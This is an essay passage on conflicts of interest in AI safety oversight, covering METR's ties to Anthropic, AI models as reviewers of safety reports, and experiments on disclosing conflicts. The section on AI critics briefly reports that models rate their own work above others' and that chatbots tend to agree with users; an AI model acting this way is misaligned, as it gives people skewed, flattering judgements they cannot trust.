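Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money, and that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone knew the money would end up with METR, but admits having no proof. METR also has other donors, including some who gave through TED's Audacious Project.

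The social ties are better documented, because METR discloses them. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

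METR also discloses Anthropic's influence over its text. In a note on independence at the top of its September summary about Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) explains that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

Gyges adds that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR would then lose little money, but it would lose the access that makes its work unusual. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of what a company of thousands is doing.

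METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. It publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and pointed out a miscounted survey answer, which a reviewer anxious to please would probably have left out. But METR did not say in May, October or November that Anthropic's models were too risky to use. The models may not have been too risky, or a reviewer with friends at the company might have been strict about the evidence but lenient about the conclusion. The published reviews would look the same in either case.

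A recheck like the one in Gujarat could help tell these explanations apart. A second team with no social ties to Anthropic would read the same private evidence and write its conclusion before seeing METR's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a natural body to choose that team, because its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so as of August, and he thought it should next time.

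### AI models as critics

An AI model can read a safety report in minutes for a few dollars, and it owns no shares and has no friends at the lab. For example, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a short section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned.

AI models are not yet good judges of safety research, however. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the highest score among several models, so the model may have had little real ability to judge proposals. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one,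 GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

A critic doesn't need good overall judgement to be useful if the person using it can check each objection. The researcher could ask a model for the ten weakest points in her case for release. If seven are wrong, she has lost an hour but found three problems. She shouldn't ask it whether the model up for release is safe, because she can't check that answer and would be tempted to believe it if she liked it.

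A bigger problem is that the labs make the AI critics. A model trained on a company's documents and by its staff could pick up their assumptions, even if the company intended no bias. Models also seem to favour their own work. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good.

The researcher can reduce this problem by using models from several companies and removing every lab's name from the report. She should also present it as someone else's work, since chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to. But if the test results are confidential, she may be allowed to show them only to Claude. An open-weight model from another company, running on Anthropic's computers, would give her a second opinion without sending the results outside Anthropic.

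### What disclosure does to advice

The usual remedy for a remaining conflict of interest is to disclose it so that readers can allow for it, but disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 by asking students to guess the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined it closely suggested a figure. The guessers and some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, but other advisers were paid more when it was high. The researchers told some of the guessers about this conflict.

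| | Average advice | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Advisers raised their figures by $4.00 when they knew that the guesser had been warned. The guessers discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher than without the warning. Some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

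Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many to decline, and their advice improved. A disclosure requirement might therefore do the most good before a researcher accepts equity, if she knows she will have to state the amount in everything she publishes. Sah later found that disclosure could also make advice less biased in settings that reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first.

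Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In experiments that Sah, Loewenstein and Daylian Cain published in 2013, people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. At a lab, the form for a release decision could list each evaluator's holdings, and managers could read it before meeting the evaluators.

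Expert readers may discount company-funded research without enough regard for its quality. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported a study in which 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, and they discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. A reader who treats every Anthropic paper this way will miss some good evidence. Funding is a reason to check a paper's methods more closely before deciding how much to trust it.

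### Disclosures in practice

Many disclosures give readers too little information. For example, readers can't tell from "The author is employed by Anthropic" how much the author stands to gain or from which conclusion.

Karnofsky gave a better disclosure in 2024, when he was moving to a think tank to work on AI policy. In a comment on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He argued that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, even if she sold every share. He added that he had publicly said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it had any effect.

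Readers can compare that last claim with what he recommends, but he did not say how much the shares were worth, and the claim went out of date. By 2026 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had led the revision that removed its commitment to pause, which probably did not lower the share price. He may have been right about the revision, but anyone relying on the 2024 disclosure would have misjudged his interest in it, so disclosures need updating with each new recommendation.

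RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, requires more detail. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), three authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and that two of them own part of it. They also list the recommendations that could expand its market, including new standards for security testing, so a sceptical reader knows which ones to check closely. A fourth author does the same for a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

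The statement isn't complete. Another author works for Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products, and the disclosure doesn't mention her.

RAND also gave the disclosure to the paper's peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' companies. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that such information sharpens reviewers' scrutiny. But in the largest trial of the idea, which covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 papers at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues reported in 2019 that telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference to their ratings. Asking reviewers specific questions about bias, as RAND did, may work better than only giving them the information.

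The researcher at Anthropic could attach a note like this to her advice on the next model: "I own about $10 million of Anthropic stock and can't yet sell most of it. I would probably gain if you accept section 3, which argues that the failed runs were harmless. I put the chance of a serious incident at 2%. A colleague at a university, who owns no AI shares, read the same logs and put it at 6%." The last sentence is the most useful. Without it, readers would have to guess how much to discount her advice, and the students with the coin jars discounted too little.
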